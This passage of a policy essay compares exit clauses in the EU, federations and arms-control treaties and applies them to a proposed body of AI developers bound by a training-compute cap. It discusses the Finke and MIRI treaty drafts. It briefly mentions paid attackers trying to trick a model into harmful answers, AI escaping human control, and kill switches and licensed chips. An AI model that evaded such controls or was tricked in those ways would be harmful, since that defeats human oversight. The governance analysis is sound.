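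The paper's other method uses a survey of about 7,000 British companies to compare those that had strong links to the EU before the referendum with those that had few. It measures the links by exports, imports, EU workers, EU regulation, directors' nationality and ownership. The estimated losses are smaller than those from the comparison of countries. The method controls for how badly the pandemic hit each company, but it probably understates the total loss, because companies without direct links also suffered when their customers did. Investment was 12% to 13% lower in the paper's later version, compared with 12% to 18% in the first.

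The economist Julian Jessop disputes both estimates. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, he calculates that the British economy has grown by about 12% since 2016. Another 8% would have made it the fastest-growing in the G7 group of rich countries apart from the United States, which he considers unlikely. He prefers to compare the UK with Germany and France, and finds that its output per person grew slightly faster than Germany's and slightly slower than France's. He also disputes the OBR's estimate, arguing that strong exports of services have largely made up for weak trade in goods, so trade is perhaps a few per cent lower than it would have been, not 15%. The OBR, however, judged in 2024 that its 15% assumption was broadly on track.

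Jessop is right that the American boom inflates some of the comparisons. But his benchmark has a similar weakness, since Germany lost its cheap Russian gas in 2022 and both benchmark countries lost some trade with the UK. The company data are harder for him to explain, because they do not depend on which countries are compared. Bloom and colleagues put the loss of productivity at 3% to 4%, near the OBR's figure, and most of the remaining gap between the two estimates comes from lower employment, which Jessop finds especially implausible. A loss of several per cent therefore seems likely, and 8% may well be too high.

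The timing of the loss matters as much as its size for the design of an exit clause. The Centre for European Reform (2026) describes a persistent drag on growth rather than a sudden collapse. Such slow damage is a weak deterrent to a government facing an election the next year. Economists surveyed around the time of the referendum had predicted an average loss of about 4%. Bloom and colleagues think the actual loss was greater partly because the process took so long, so a long notice period can itself be expensive.

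### Support for leaving elsewhere

In March 2018, 40% of EU citizens expected other countries to follow the United Kingdom out of the EU, but by March 2026 only 18% did, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026). No other state has given notice to leave. Most populist parties have stopped campaigning to leave and now want to change the EU from inside, though Germany's AfD is an exception. In the EU's July 2026 survey, 74% of respondents thought their country benefited from membership, which equals the record, as reported in Népszava's *Eurobarométer* (2026).

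Bertelsmann Stiftung attributes the change to the UK's long and messy exit. That is plausible, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made membership more attractive, and the polls don't show how much each contributed. Discontent with the EU also persists. *A decade later* (Paternoster, 2026) reports that views of the EU have improved across much of Europe, even though support for some eurosceptic parties is at a high.

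British opinion has also turned against Brexit. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner, 2026) reports that 29% now think the country was right to leave and 58% think it was wrong. Most polls show support for rejoining at around 64% to 36%. Persuasion's *How solid is opinion shift on Brexit and Rejoin?* (2026) estimates that, in England and Wales, about 40% of the fall in support for staying out comes from older voters dying and younger ones reaching voting age, rather than from people changing their minds.

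Returning would be harder than revoking the notice would have been, because the UK would have to negotiate its opt-outs again. Kellner notes that support for rejoining fell to 36% when pollsters told people the UK might lose the opt-outs. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, raised the prospect of rejoining (The Irish Times, *British PM Andy Burnham raises prospect of UK rejoining European Union*, 2026). Two months later he ruled out doing so without a referendum (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Says Rejoining EU Without Referendum Would Be ‘Unthinkable’*, 2026).

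### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to dissatisfaction with an organisation, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it (voice). Easy exit weakens voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries and no longer complained. But voice needs some possibility of exit, since managers can ignore a complaint from someone who cannot leave. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps members in it long enough to try voice.

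Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, applied this to the European Community in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991). He distinguished leaving from "selective exit", in which a state stays but ignores the duties it dislikes. The Court's rulings on direct effect and primacy in 1963 and 1964 closed off selective exit. Weiler argued that governments, unable to escape the common rules, then demanded more control over making them. France boycotted the Council for seven months from mid-1965, and the compromise that ended the boycott in practice gave each state a veto over matters it considered very important. The timing fits Weiler's argument, but France's dispute was over farm funding and the Commission's powers, not the Court's rulings.

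Brexit supports parts of both accounts. Cameron used the threat of exit as Hirschman would expect, and in February 2016 the other leaders offered him limits on welfare payments to new migrants and an exemption from the aim of "ever closer union". The offer was modest, perhaps because they doubted that he wanted to leave, and it lapsed when the UK voted to leave. Since then, the evident harm from leaving has pushed eurosceptic parties elsewhere towards voice. In 2020, after the UK had left, the remaining members agreed to borrow €750 billion together for recovery from the pandemic, which the UK would probably have resisted.

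Weiler's theory explains why British discontent grew better than it explains why the UK left. The UK could not opt out of the free movement of workers, which many Leave voters opposed, and other governments could outvote it. But few members had more ways to avoid common rules, since the UK had opt-outs from the euro, Schengen and much of EU justice policy, as well as a veto over treaty change. Poland and Hungary fit the theory more closely because they stayed in the EU and their governments used their vetoes to resist rules they could not escape.

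If Weiler is right, developers that could never leave a common body would insist on a veto over its training limits. A right to leave may therefore be one of the conditions for getting them to accept majority voting.

### Exit rules for a developers' body

A developers' body could copy the EU's notice period, with every limit and inspection continuing until the last day, though two years is far longer than the notice arms control treaties usually require. It could also let the remaining members decide on extensions, as the EU does. The default when there is no exit agreement needs to be harsher than the EU's, because a developer that wants to race is content to leave without one. Departure should automatically end the developer's approval to sell models in the members' markets unless the other members agree to new terms. The developer's joining deposit should be used to settle its liabilities,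 including its share of inspection costs the body has already committed to, and the developer should remain bound to keep other members' test data confidential.

The body should let a developer revoke its notice of withdrawal, because nobody gains from forcing out a member that has decided to keep to the limit. To discourage tactical notices, it could refuse to renegotiate its rules with a member that has given notice, and double the notice period for any member that gives notice again within five years of revoking one.

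## Federations that forbid, allow or restrict secession

Only four national constitutions explicitly let part of the country leave: those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025, *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*). Elsewhere, courts and politicians have had to decide whether a region may secede, sometimes after a war. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union, and Saint Kitts and Nevis arrived at very different rules.

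### The United States and Canada

The US Constitution does not mention secession. Eleven southern states declared in 1860 and 1861 that they had left, and the federal government defeated them in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The Supreme Court did not settle the legal question until 1869, when the postwar government of Texas sued to recover federal bonds that its wartime predecessor had sold to pay for supplies. The Court could hear the case directly only if Texas was a state, so the judges had to decide whether it had ever stopped being one.

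In *Texas v. White*, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Texas had not left the Union. Chief Justice Salmon Chase reasoned that the states had declared their first union perpetual and had then adopted the Constitution to make it "more perfect", so it could hardly have become easier to dissolve. He called the result "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". The decision to secede was therefore void, although a majority of Texan voters had ratified it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Texas v. White* explains that the three dissenters thought this too formalistic, since Texas had in fact been out of the Union whatever the law was. Under Chase's ruling, a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states, and the Constitution has no procedure for giving that consent.

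Canada's Supreme Court was able to rule on secession before a crisis. In 1995, 49.4% of voters in Quebec supported sovereignty, and the federal government then asked the court whether the province could leave on its own. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the judges answered that it could not, because secession would require a constitutional amendment. But they also held that a clear majority on a clear question would create "a reciprocal obligation on all parties to Confederation to negotiate" (quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Supreme Court Breaks New Ground*). The other governments could not ignore such a vote, but it would not by itself entitle Quebec to leave. The judges declined to say what would happen if the talks failed.

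They did not define a clear majority either. Under Canada's Clarity Act of 2000, the federal House of Commons decides whether the question was clear and whether enough people voted to leave. The Act gives no number, as LawNow points out. The country that a province wants to leave therefore judges whether the province's vote was clear enough. Quebec's legislature responded with a law under which 50% plus one vote is enough.

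Alberta held the most recent vote on 19 October 2026. Voters chose whether to remain in Canada or to "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" for a binding referendum on separation (Liang, *Albertans have voted to remain in Canada*, 2026). About 75% chose to remain, on the preliminary count (BNN Bloomberg, *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates*, 2026). A separatist win would only have led to another referendum. This suggests that the Court's procedure has become the accepted route, though a three-to-one defeat did not test it much.

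### Nevis and the Soviet Union

Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, gives the right to leave only to the smaller one. Nevis has about a quarter of the population and does not need the consent of Saint Kitts, but it has to clear several hurdles:

- The Nevis assembly must wait at least 90 days after the introduction of a secession bill before debating it, and two-thirds of the elected members must then vote for it (Nevis Island Administration's *Separation of Nevis from Saint Christopher*).
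- The island's government must publish its proposals for a future constitution well before the referendum, so that voters can discuss them. A British minister explained this part of the design to the House of Lords in Hansard (1983), and the period is six months.
- At least two-thirds of the votes cast in a referendum on Nevis must be in favour.

On 10 August 1998, 2,427 people in Nevis voted to leave the federation with St Kitts and 1,498 voted to stay. Nevis stayed because the 61.8% in favour was less than the two-thirds required, a threshold the vote would have reached if 190 people had changed sides. A commission and later a task force recommended changes to the constitution, according to the Government of St Kitts and Nevis' *The Constitution*, but the 1983 text is still in force.

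The Soviet constitution had given its republics a right to secede since 1924, but no procedure for using it. After Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet parliament wrote one within weeks. The *Law on Secession from the USSR* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History) required the support of two-thirds of all permanent residents with the right to vote, whereas Nevis counts only votes cast. At 80% turnout, secession would have needed 83% of the votes. Turnout in Nevis was about 58%, so even a unanimous vote there would have failed under the Soviet rule.

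A republic that won its referendum then faced a transition of up to five years. Towards the end, a tenth of the voters could demand a second referendum, and the republic had to stay unless at least two-thirds of eligible voters supported leaving. The three Baltic republics ignored the law and organised their own votes in early 1991. About 76% of eligible voters in Lithuania chose independence, but only about 65% did in Latvia and Estonia, so those two would have missed the threshold despite winning roughly three-quarters of the votes cast. The official procedure was so difficult that the republics had little reason to follow it, and none completed it before the Soviet Union broke up that December.

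### Whether to put a right to secede in writing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against a secession clause in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), as the Soviet Union was falling apart. He accepts that a region may sometimes have good moral reasons to leave but argues that a constitution should not give it a legal right to do so. With that right, a rich region could threaten to leave whenever the majority proposed a tax it disliked, and would in effect have a veto that the constitution never gave it. Ordinary politics would suffer too, because a group that can easily leave has less reason to seek change from within, as Hirschman argued, and is less willing to accept losing a vote.

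Members would also invest less in common projects. Suppose five members would each gain 3 from a shared testing centre that costs 12. The total benefit of 15 justifies building it. But if two of them may leave before paying, the other three risk spending 12 to gain 9 and may decide not to build it. Sunstein would protect minorities in other ways, such as regional self-government, civil rights and courts that can overrule the majority.

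The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that Sunstein had considered only an easy right to leave. The US Constitution allows amendments but requires large majorities in Congress and among the states, so nobody can routinely threaten one. A secession clause could work similarly, with high thresholds and waiting periods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*. Buchanan adds that some members may refuse to join a new union unless they can leave.

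Buchanan takes a stricter view of secession without consent. He argues that a group has a right to secede this way only as a last resort against serious injustice: large-scale violations of human rights, the unjust annexation of its territory, or the state's persistent violation of an agreement on self-government. This protects just states from unilateral secession and gives unjust states a reason to improve. Critics object that national identity, not injustice, drives most independence movements. Buchanan's defenders answer that such groups can have self-government without a state of their own.

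Daniel Weinstock, another political philosopher, defends a legal procedure for secession in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001). Secessionist movements appear whether or not the law allows secession, and a ban leaves them no lawful way to pursue it. A procedure can require them to ask a clear question, wait, and win more than a momentary majority. It can also reassure a minority that it is not trapped, which may make it less eager to leave.

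The evidence gives Weinstock some support. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, studied how the world's constitutions treated secession between 1789 and 2015. They found that ambiguity lets secessionist movements gain support and leads to more violence, but does not improve their chances of success. However, countries do not choose their clauses at random, so some of the difference may come from the conflicts that led them to include or omit a secession clause. The finding also supports settling the question explicitly, which a clear ban would do as well as a clear right.

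A written secession clause can matter even if no court can enforce it. *Constitutional secession clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) models a federation of three members in which one is at a disadvantage. Either that member leaves and the others let it go, or it stays because they would punish it for leaving. Both outcomes are stable in the same game, and all three members know from the clause which one to expect. If a developers' body wrote down its exit penalties in advance, each remaining member could similarly count on the others to apply them.

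### Which premises fit a small voluntary body

Sunstein's concern about threats to leave applies more strongly to a small body than to a country. The United States would survive the loss of one state out of 50, but in a body of five developers, one departure, like one exemption, could lead the rest to abandon the limit one by one. The investment problem applies too, though a developers' body would share far less than a country does and could deduct the cost from a departing member's deposit. His concern about democratic politics applies least, since the body would have no common electorate and its members would bargain with each other from the start.

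His argument also assumes that the union already exists, whereas a voluntary body has to persuade members to join. Buchanan's point about inducement is stronger here, and Leventoglu and colleagues model it formally. Suppose two members each produce 10 a year alone and 24 together. Each year one of them controls the union and proposes how to divide the 24. If the other refuses, each produces 10 alone but loses 3 to the deadlock, which leaves 7. The member in control therefore needs to offer only 7 and keeps 17.

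A weaker member that is in control 30% of the time gets an average of 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 7 = 10, the same as it would get alone. With any less control it refuses to join, although the union could make both members better off. If each member can leave at a one-off loss of 1, the stronger member has to make better offers to keep its partner, and the weaker one is willing to join even if it is in control just over 12.5% of the time. Nobody leaves in the model, because the possibility of leaving is enough to change the offers.

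Leventoglu and colleagues think secession clauses are rare in federations partly because potential members doubt they could use them. A federal government can block an exit, and the ties within a country become too deep to cut easily. Some federations may also lack a clause because a conqueror created them without the members' consent. Exit clauses are more common in treaties, appearing in 60% of a sample of 142 international agreements. A developers' body would be much closer to a treaty than to a federation.

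However, the model leaves out the greatest danger of a developer leaving the body. In the model, the remaining member loses only the gains from cooperation, but a developer that leaves can also race and endanger everyone. The others might loosen the training limit to keep it from leaving, and the exit right would then weaken the rule it was supposed to make acceptable. Members should be free to offer an unhappy developer a lower share of the costs or more say over testing, but not a higher limit.

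Only one of Buchanan's three injustices, the broken agreement on self-government, has a close equivalent in a body for AI developers. If the independent tribunal found that the body had repeatedly used powers its members had never given it, a developer could be entitled to leave on shorter notice. The body could avoid this by correcting the breach.

### Four exit clauses for a developers' body

| Clause | Closest case | What it protects | What it risks |
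|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | United States | The training limit and shared investments | Developers refuse to join, or simply stop complying |
| Exit after negotiation | Canada | The interests of the remaining members | Talks that never end |
| Exit by a high internal threshold | Nevis | The body, against a sudden or narrow decision | A threshold that one owner can meet alone, or that nobody can |
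| Free exit after notice | The Soviet constitution, on paper | Members' willingness to join | Threats to leave, and a head start for the leaver |

A ban on leaving would be the best clause if the body could enforce it and developers would still sign, but neither is likely. The United States enforced its ban with an army, and a weaker developer would worry that the leading developers could permanently set the rules against it.

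Exit after negotiation gives the other members time to settle costs, confidential data and future market access. Tushnet (2025) observes in *E Uno Plures* that existing treaties can provide ready-made terms for a negotiated separation, and the body could attach a model exit agreement to its founding treaty. The Canadian version has no rule for what happens if talks fail. The EU's Article 50, in effect a fifth design, solves this by letting the state leave after two years even without an agreement. Canada's House of Commons judges whether the leaver has met the conditions, but the body's remaining members should not have this role because they have an interest in saying no.

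A clause that lets members leave freely after giving notice is the easiest kind to accept and also to abuse. It holds a departing member to the limit only during the notice period, so the protection it gives depends almost entirely on how long that period is and what the other members can do before it ends.

#### Whose vote would count inside a company

An internal threshold makes sense only if the body's founders specify who votes. Shareholders are the obvious voters, but Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he would need few allies to reach two-thirds. Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, whose two founders together hold about half of the votes. Outside investors would be a weak safeguard even where their votes mattered, because they profit if the company wins the race.

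Employees know more about the risks, and more than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier". But many own shares in their employer, and managers decide whom to hire and dismiss. The vote would have to be secret and limited to people already employed some months before the announcement. It would be better to count only the votes cast, because a Soviet-style count of all eligible staff would let managers win by discouraging people from voting to leave, or lose because too few people voted.

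A more practical rule would require approval from both two-thirds of the board and a majority of a group with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic already has a similar group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and can elect most of the board. Other developers would need to create such a group and write its veto into their corporate charters, because otherwise the owners could abolish it just before a vote to leave. Even then, the rule would not stop a company from leaving if its directors and trustees all believed they could build the technology more safely than their rivals.

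The best rule to copy from these cases is the requirement that Nevis publish a plan before its referendum. Six months before its internal vote, a developer that wanted to leave would have to publish how fast it intended to train, which tests it would still run and who would inspect them. The other members and their governments could then prepare, and the developer's staff could object while the company was still bound by the limit.

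## Withdrawal clauses in arms control and in draft AI treaties

A state that wants to leave a treaty normally follows the treaty's own withdrawal clause. If the treaty has none, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines whether the state may leave.

### Treaties without an exit clause

Under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state needs every other party's consent to leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to leave. Even with such a right, Article 56 requires at least twelve months' notice. These general rules mattered for the EU before it had an exit clause. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of all the other parties, and it is still a member.

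Under Article 62, a fundamental change of circumstances releases a state only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Hungary invoked this argument to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, although communism had collapsed and scientists knew much more about the environmental damage.

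Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a member of an AI treaty might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators would almost certainly foresee this one. They would do better to include a rule for it in the treaty.

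### The "extraordinary events" clause

Many arms control treaties since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 contain nearly the same exit clause. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give notice and usually has to explain those events. The departing state judges for itself whether its reasons qualify, so the other members can dispute them but have few legal ways to keep it in.

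Environmental treaties tend not to require a state to give a reason for withdrawing. A draft UN treaty on plastic pollution, in UNEP's *Output text of the Legal Drafting Group* (2025), would let a state leave on one year's notice once it has been a member for three years. The table compares some older treaties, most of which Finke also surveys.

| Treaty | Notice period | Reason required? | Departures |
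|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending in December 1936 at the earliest | No | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after the first three years | No | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
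| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, or longer if the state is at war | Yes | None |

Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as six months, but the treaty text requires three.

#### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty, asked to see two sites that North Korea had not declared. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave. On 11 June, one day before the notice was due to take effect, it suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

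On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already run in 1993. Many members rejected this argument, and the membership has never agreed on whether North Korea has left. The dispute made little practical difference, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors a few weeks before the announcement and went on to test its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

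#### The United States and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the United States' right to leave. After the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

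The United States complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty until its last day but lost little time by doing so. The army began clearing ground for a missile site at Fort Greely, Alaska, in the summer of 2001, before the government gave notice, and started on the silos two days after the treaty ended. A notice period delays only what the treaty forbids, so a departing member can use it for preparations that remain legal.

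### How often states leave, and why they want the right

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer treats exit clauses as a kind of insurance. Governments cannot foresee how a treaty will work out. If they can leave when it turns out badly, more of them will sign and they will accept more demanding duties, but each promise becomes less credible. Helfer counted about 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004.

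*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require at least that much notice. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require only three months, even though a sudden departure from either could be unusually dangerous. A likely explanation is that governments insist on keeping their freedom to react when national security is at stake.

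In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied withdrawals from international organisations rather than from treaties. Their dataset covers 493 organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. They found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences diverged from those of other members, when others had left, and when few of the organisation's members were democracies. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. These findings are correlations, and a single government can quickly change the rate of withdrawal. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, though not all of them would count as organisations in this dataset.

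The finding that departures spread is worrying for a training limit, which may depend on its least tolerant member. It also fits a recent case in arms control, in which Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A threat from outside a treaty can therefore lead members to leave even if every member has obeyed it.

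Some states give notice of withdrawal and then stay. The Gambia and South Africa both gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, then revoked their notices early in 2017. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, describes a wider trend in Africa towards recognising a right to revoke a withdrawal or giving parliaments the power to decide whether to withdraw.

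### Finke's terms for an AI treaty

Finke asks how a treaty that limits AI development should loosen its limits or end. He assumes that the treaty caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and that the NATO countries and China are members while some countries with weaker AI industries stay outside. In this scenario, the members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

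He judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition captures whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper.
- **Sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks and benefits changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
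- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

His ratings show that no condition does well on all four.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
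| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions the members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without incidents is weak evidence that the cap can be lifted safely, because AI that was safe under the cap may not be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. If the treaty could end only after certain states had joined a global AI project, any of those states could prolong it by refusing to join.

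Preparedness is the most accurate condition but is hard to define. It covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand shocks such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The members could ask a council of experts to judge it, or require a model that well-paid attackers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes one such test, in which attackers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people found one within five days.

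Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. The cap applies from the start, and the treaty runs for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. These must address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the treaty for two more years or end it. Finke bases this design on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. AI develops too fast for that order, so Finke puts the limits first and leaves the conditions for relaxing them until later.

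The weakness is that an extension needs the members' consent, so a member that wants to race can refuse and wait for the treaty to lapse. The two-year deadline in the EU's Article 50 puts pressure on the member that is leaving, but this deadline would put it on the members that want to keep the cap. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a similar deadline. The two countries extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire, but had no replacement ready when it ended in February 2026. A safer default would keep the cap in force until the members agreed on conditions for relaxing it. Finke does suggest letting a subset of the members approve the conditions, which would make it harder for one state to block them.

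### Whether four months is long enough

Under Finke's proposal, a single member may also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He derives this period from the time it takes to build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest schedule planned for a much larger, one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider could reach it.

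If its rival builds at record speed, a threatened member can therefore safely give at most four months' notice. The calculation does not show how long the remaining members need to respond to a withdrawal. Finke acknowledges that construction times may fall and that his reasoning assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion.

A large member already has data centres, which it may use to run existing models, and it can switch them to training on the day its notice expires. Construction time is therefore the wrong measure for the remaining members. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 computing operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of these chips would perform 10^24 operations in under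 three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days.

Members with spare chips could respond as quickly as the leaver if they gave notice at once or agreed to suspend the cap. If a gigawatt data centre took 12 months to build, a member that needed one would be ready eight months after the leaver, even if it started on the day of the notice. That delay is longer than the current American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months, so four months' notice is too short to protect a member that lacks spare capacity.

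Longer notice would give that member more time, but an honest member would then have to wait while an outsider overtook it. The treaty can avoid this dilemma by allowing the cap to be raised for everyone if an outsider races ahead. No member would then need to leave quickly because of an outsider, and the treaty could make those leaving for other reasons wait a year or more.

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers. But that treaty allowed members to leave after a fixed term, and Japan gave notice in time to leave on the earliest possible date. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a minimum term than for a ban on leaving.

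### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty with a much stricter exit. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any other run above 10^22. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

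An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body tracks the chips, checks how they are used and proposes changes to the limits, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency its director can change the limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states that takes most decisions by majority. Requiring consensus between two rivals protects each of them better than majority voting would, but makes deadlock more likely.

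#### What a departing state must give up

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes the treaty permanent but lets a state leave after "extraordinary events" on 12 months' notice. During those months, the state must help the other members ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. MIRI's reason is that the treaty's members would probably own most of the world's AI hardware, so a departing member could be more dangerous than a country that never joined.

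Other articles would weaken a potential leaver in advance. Members could sell chipmaking equipment to each other only with the Council's consent, which would depend partly on the risk that the buyer might withdraw. The Council could also cap annual production of AI chips, so that members could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a stock that would shorten the race after a withdrawal. Scher and colleagues also considered having countries scrap their existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a leaver might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could go on using existing AI.

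#### Doubts about the exit terms

Scher and colleagues write that the treaty needs barriers to withdrawal but that these are difficult to create in practice, citing North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. They also found no real precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment. They mention stronger barriers that the draft leaves out, including kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and placing key data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The related draft on the book's website acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

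The duty to surrender chips is least likely to work on the states it is meant for. A government that leaves to build superintelligence will not spend its last year of membership disarming, and a government willing to disarm has little reason to leave. The Soviet secession law of 1990 had a similar fault, since its procedure was so unattractive that the republics ignored it. Under the Council's voting rule, the United States or China could also veto the arrangements for its own chips, because Articles III and XV make no exception for a Council member that is leaving. The EU avoids this by excluding a departing state from the other members' decisions about its withdrawal.

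If a state left MIRI's draft treaty and raced to develop advanced AI, the remaining members could take what the draft calls protective actions. These start with sanctions and can escalate to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member may act before the Council reviews its action. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers. The draft also relies on incentives to join and stay, such as giving members access to supervised computing power and banning imports of AI services from non-members.

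A developers' body could also use licensed chips. If a developer's chips needed the body's approval every month to take part in large training runs, the body could stop those runs when the developer left, however short the notice. Scher and colleagues think the most relevant estimate for secure controls of this kind is two to five more years of development. Until then, the body could adapt the rule in the nuclear weapons ban that delays a warring state's exit, so that a developer's withdrawal would not take effect while the tribunal was hearing a case against it. To prevent a repeat of North Korea's one-day notice, a developer that suspended its withdrawal would have to restart the notice period if it later decided to leave.

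### The World AI Cooperation Organization

These treaties exist only as proposals, but China has founded an organisation of states for AI. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. The agreement remained open to new members after the ceremony, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

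Joining WAICO appears to be easy. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the pre-signing plans for WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. China intended to admit any sovereign state without testing its values or political system, whereas the Global Partnership on AI, for example, expects its members to share democratic values. Under the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, a list that does not include companies.

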